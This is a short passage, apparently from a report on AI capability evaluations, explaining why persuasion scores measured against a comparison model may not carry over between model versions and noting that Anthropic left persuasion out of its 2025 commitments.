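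Many persuasion scores also come from comparing a model with another model, so a snapshot's score may not carry over if the comparison model changes, as it did for o1-preview. Developers can avoid this by testing both versions against the same set of human-written messages. They would still need a danger threshold to complete the rule-out calculation. In 2025, Anthropic left persuasion out of its commitments because it did not think the capability was well enough understood.
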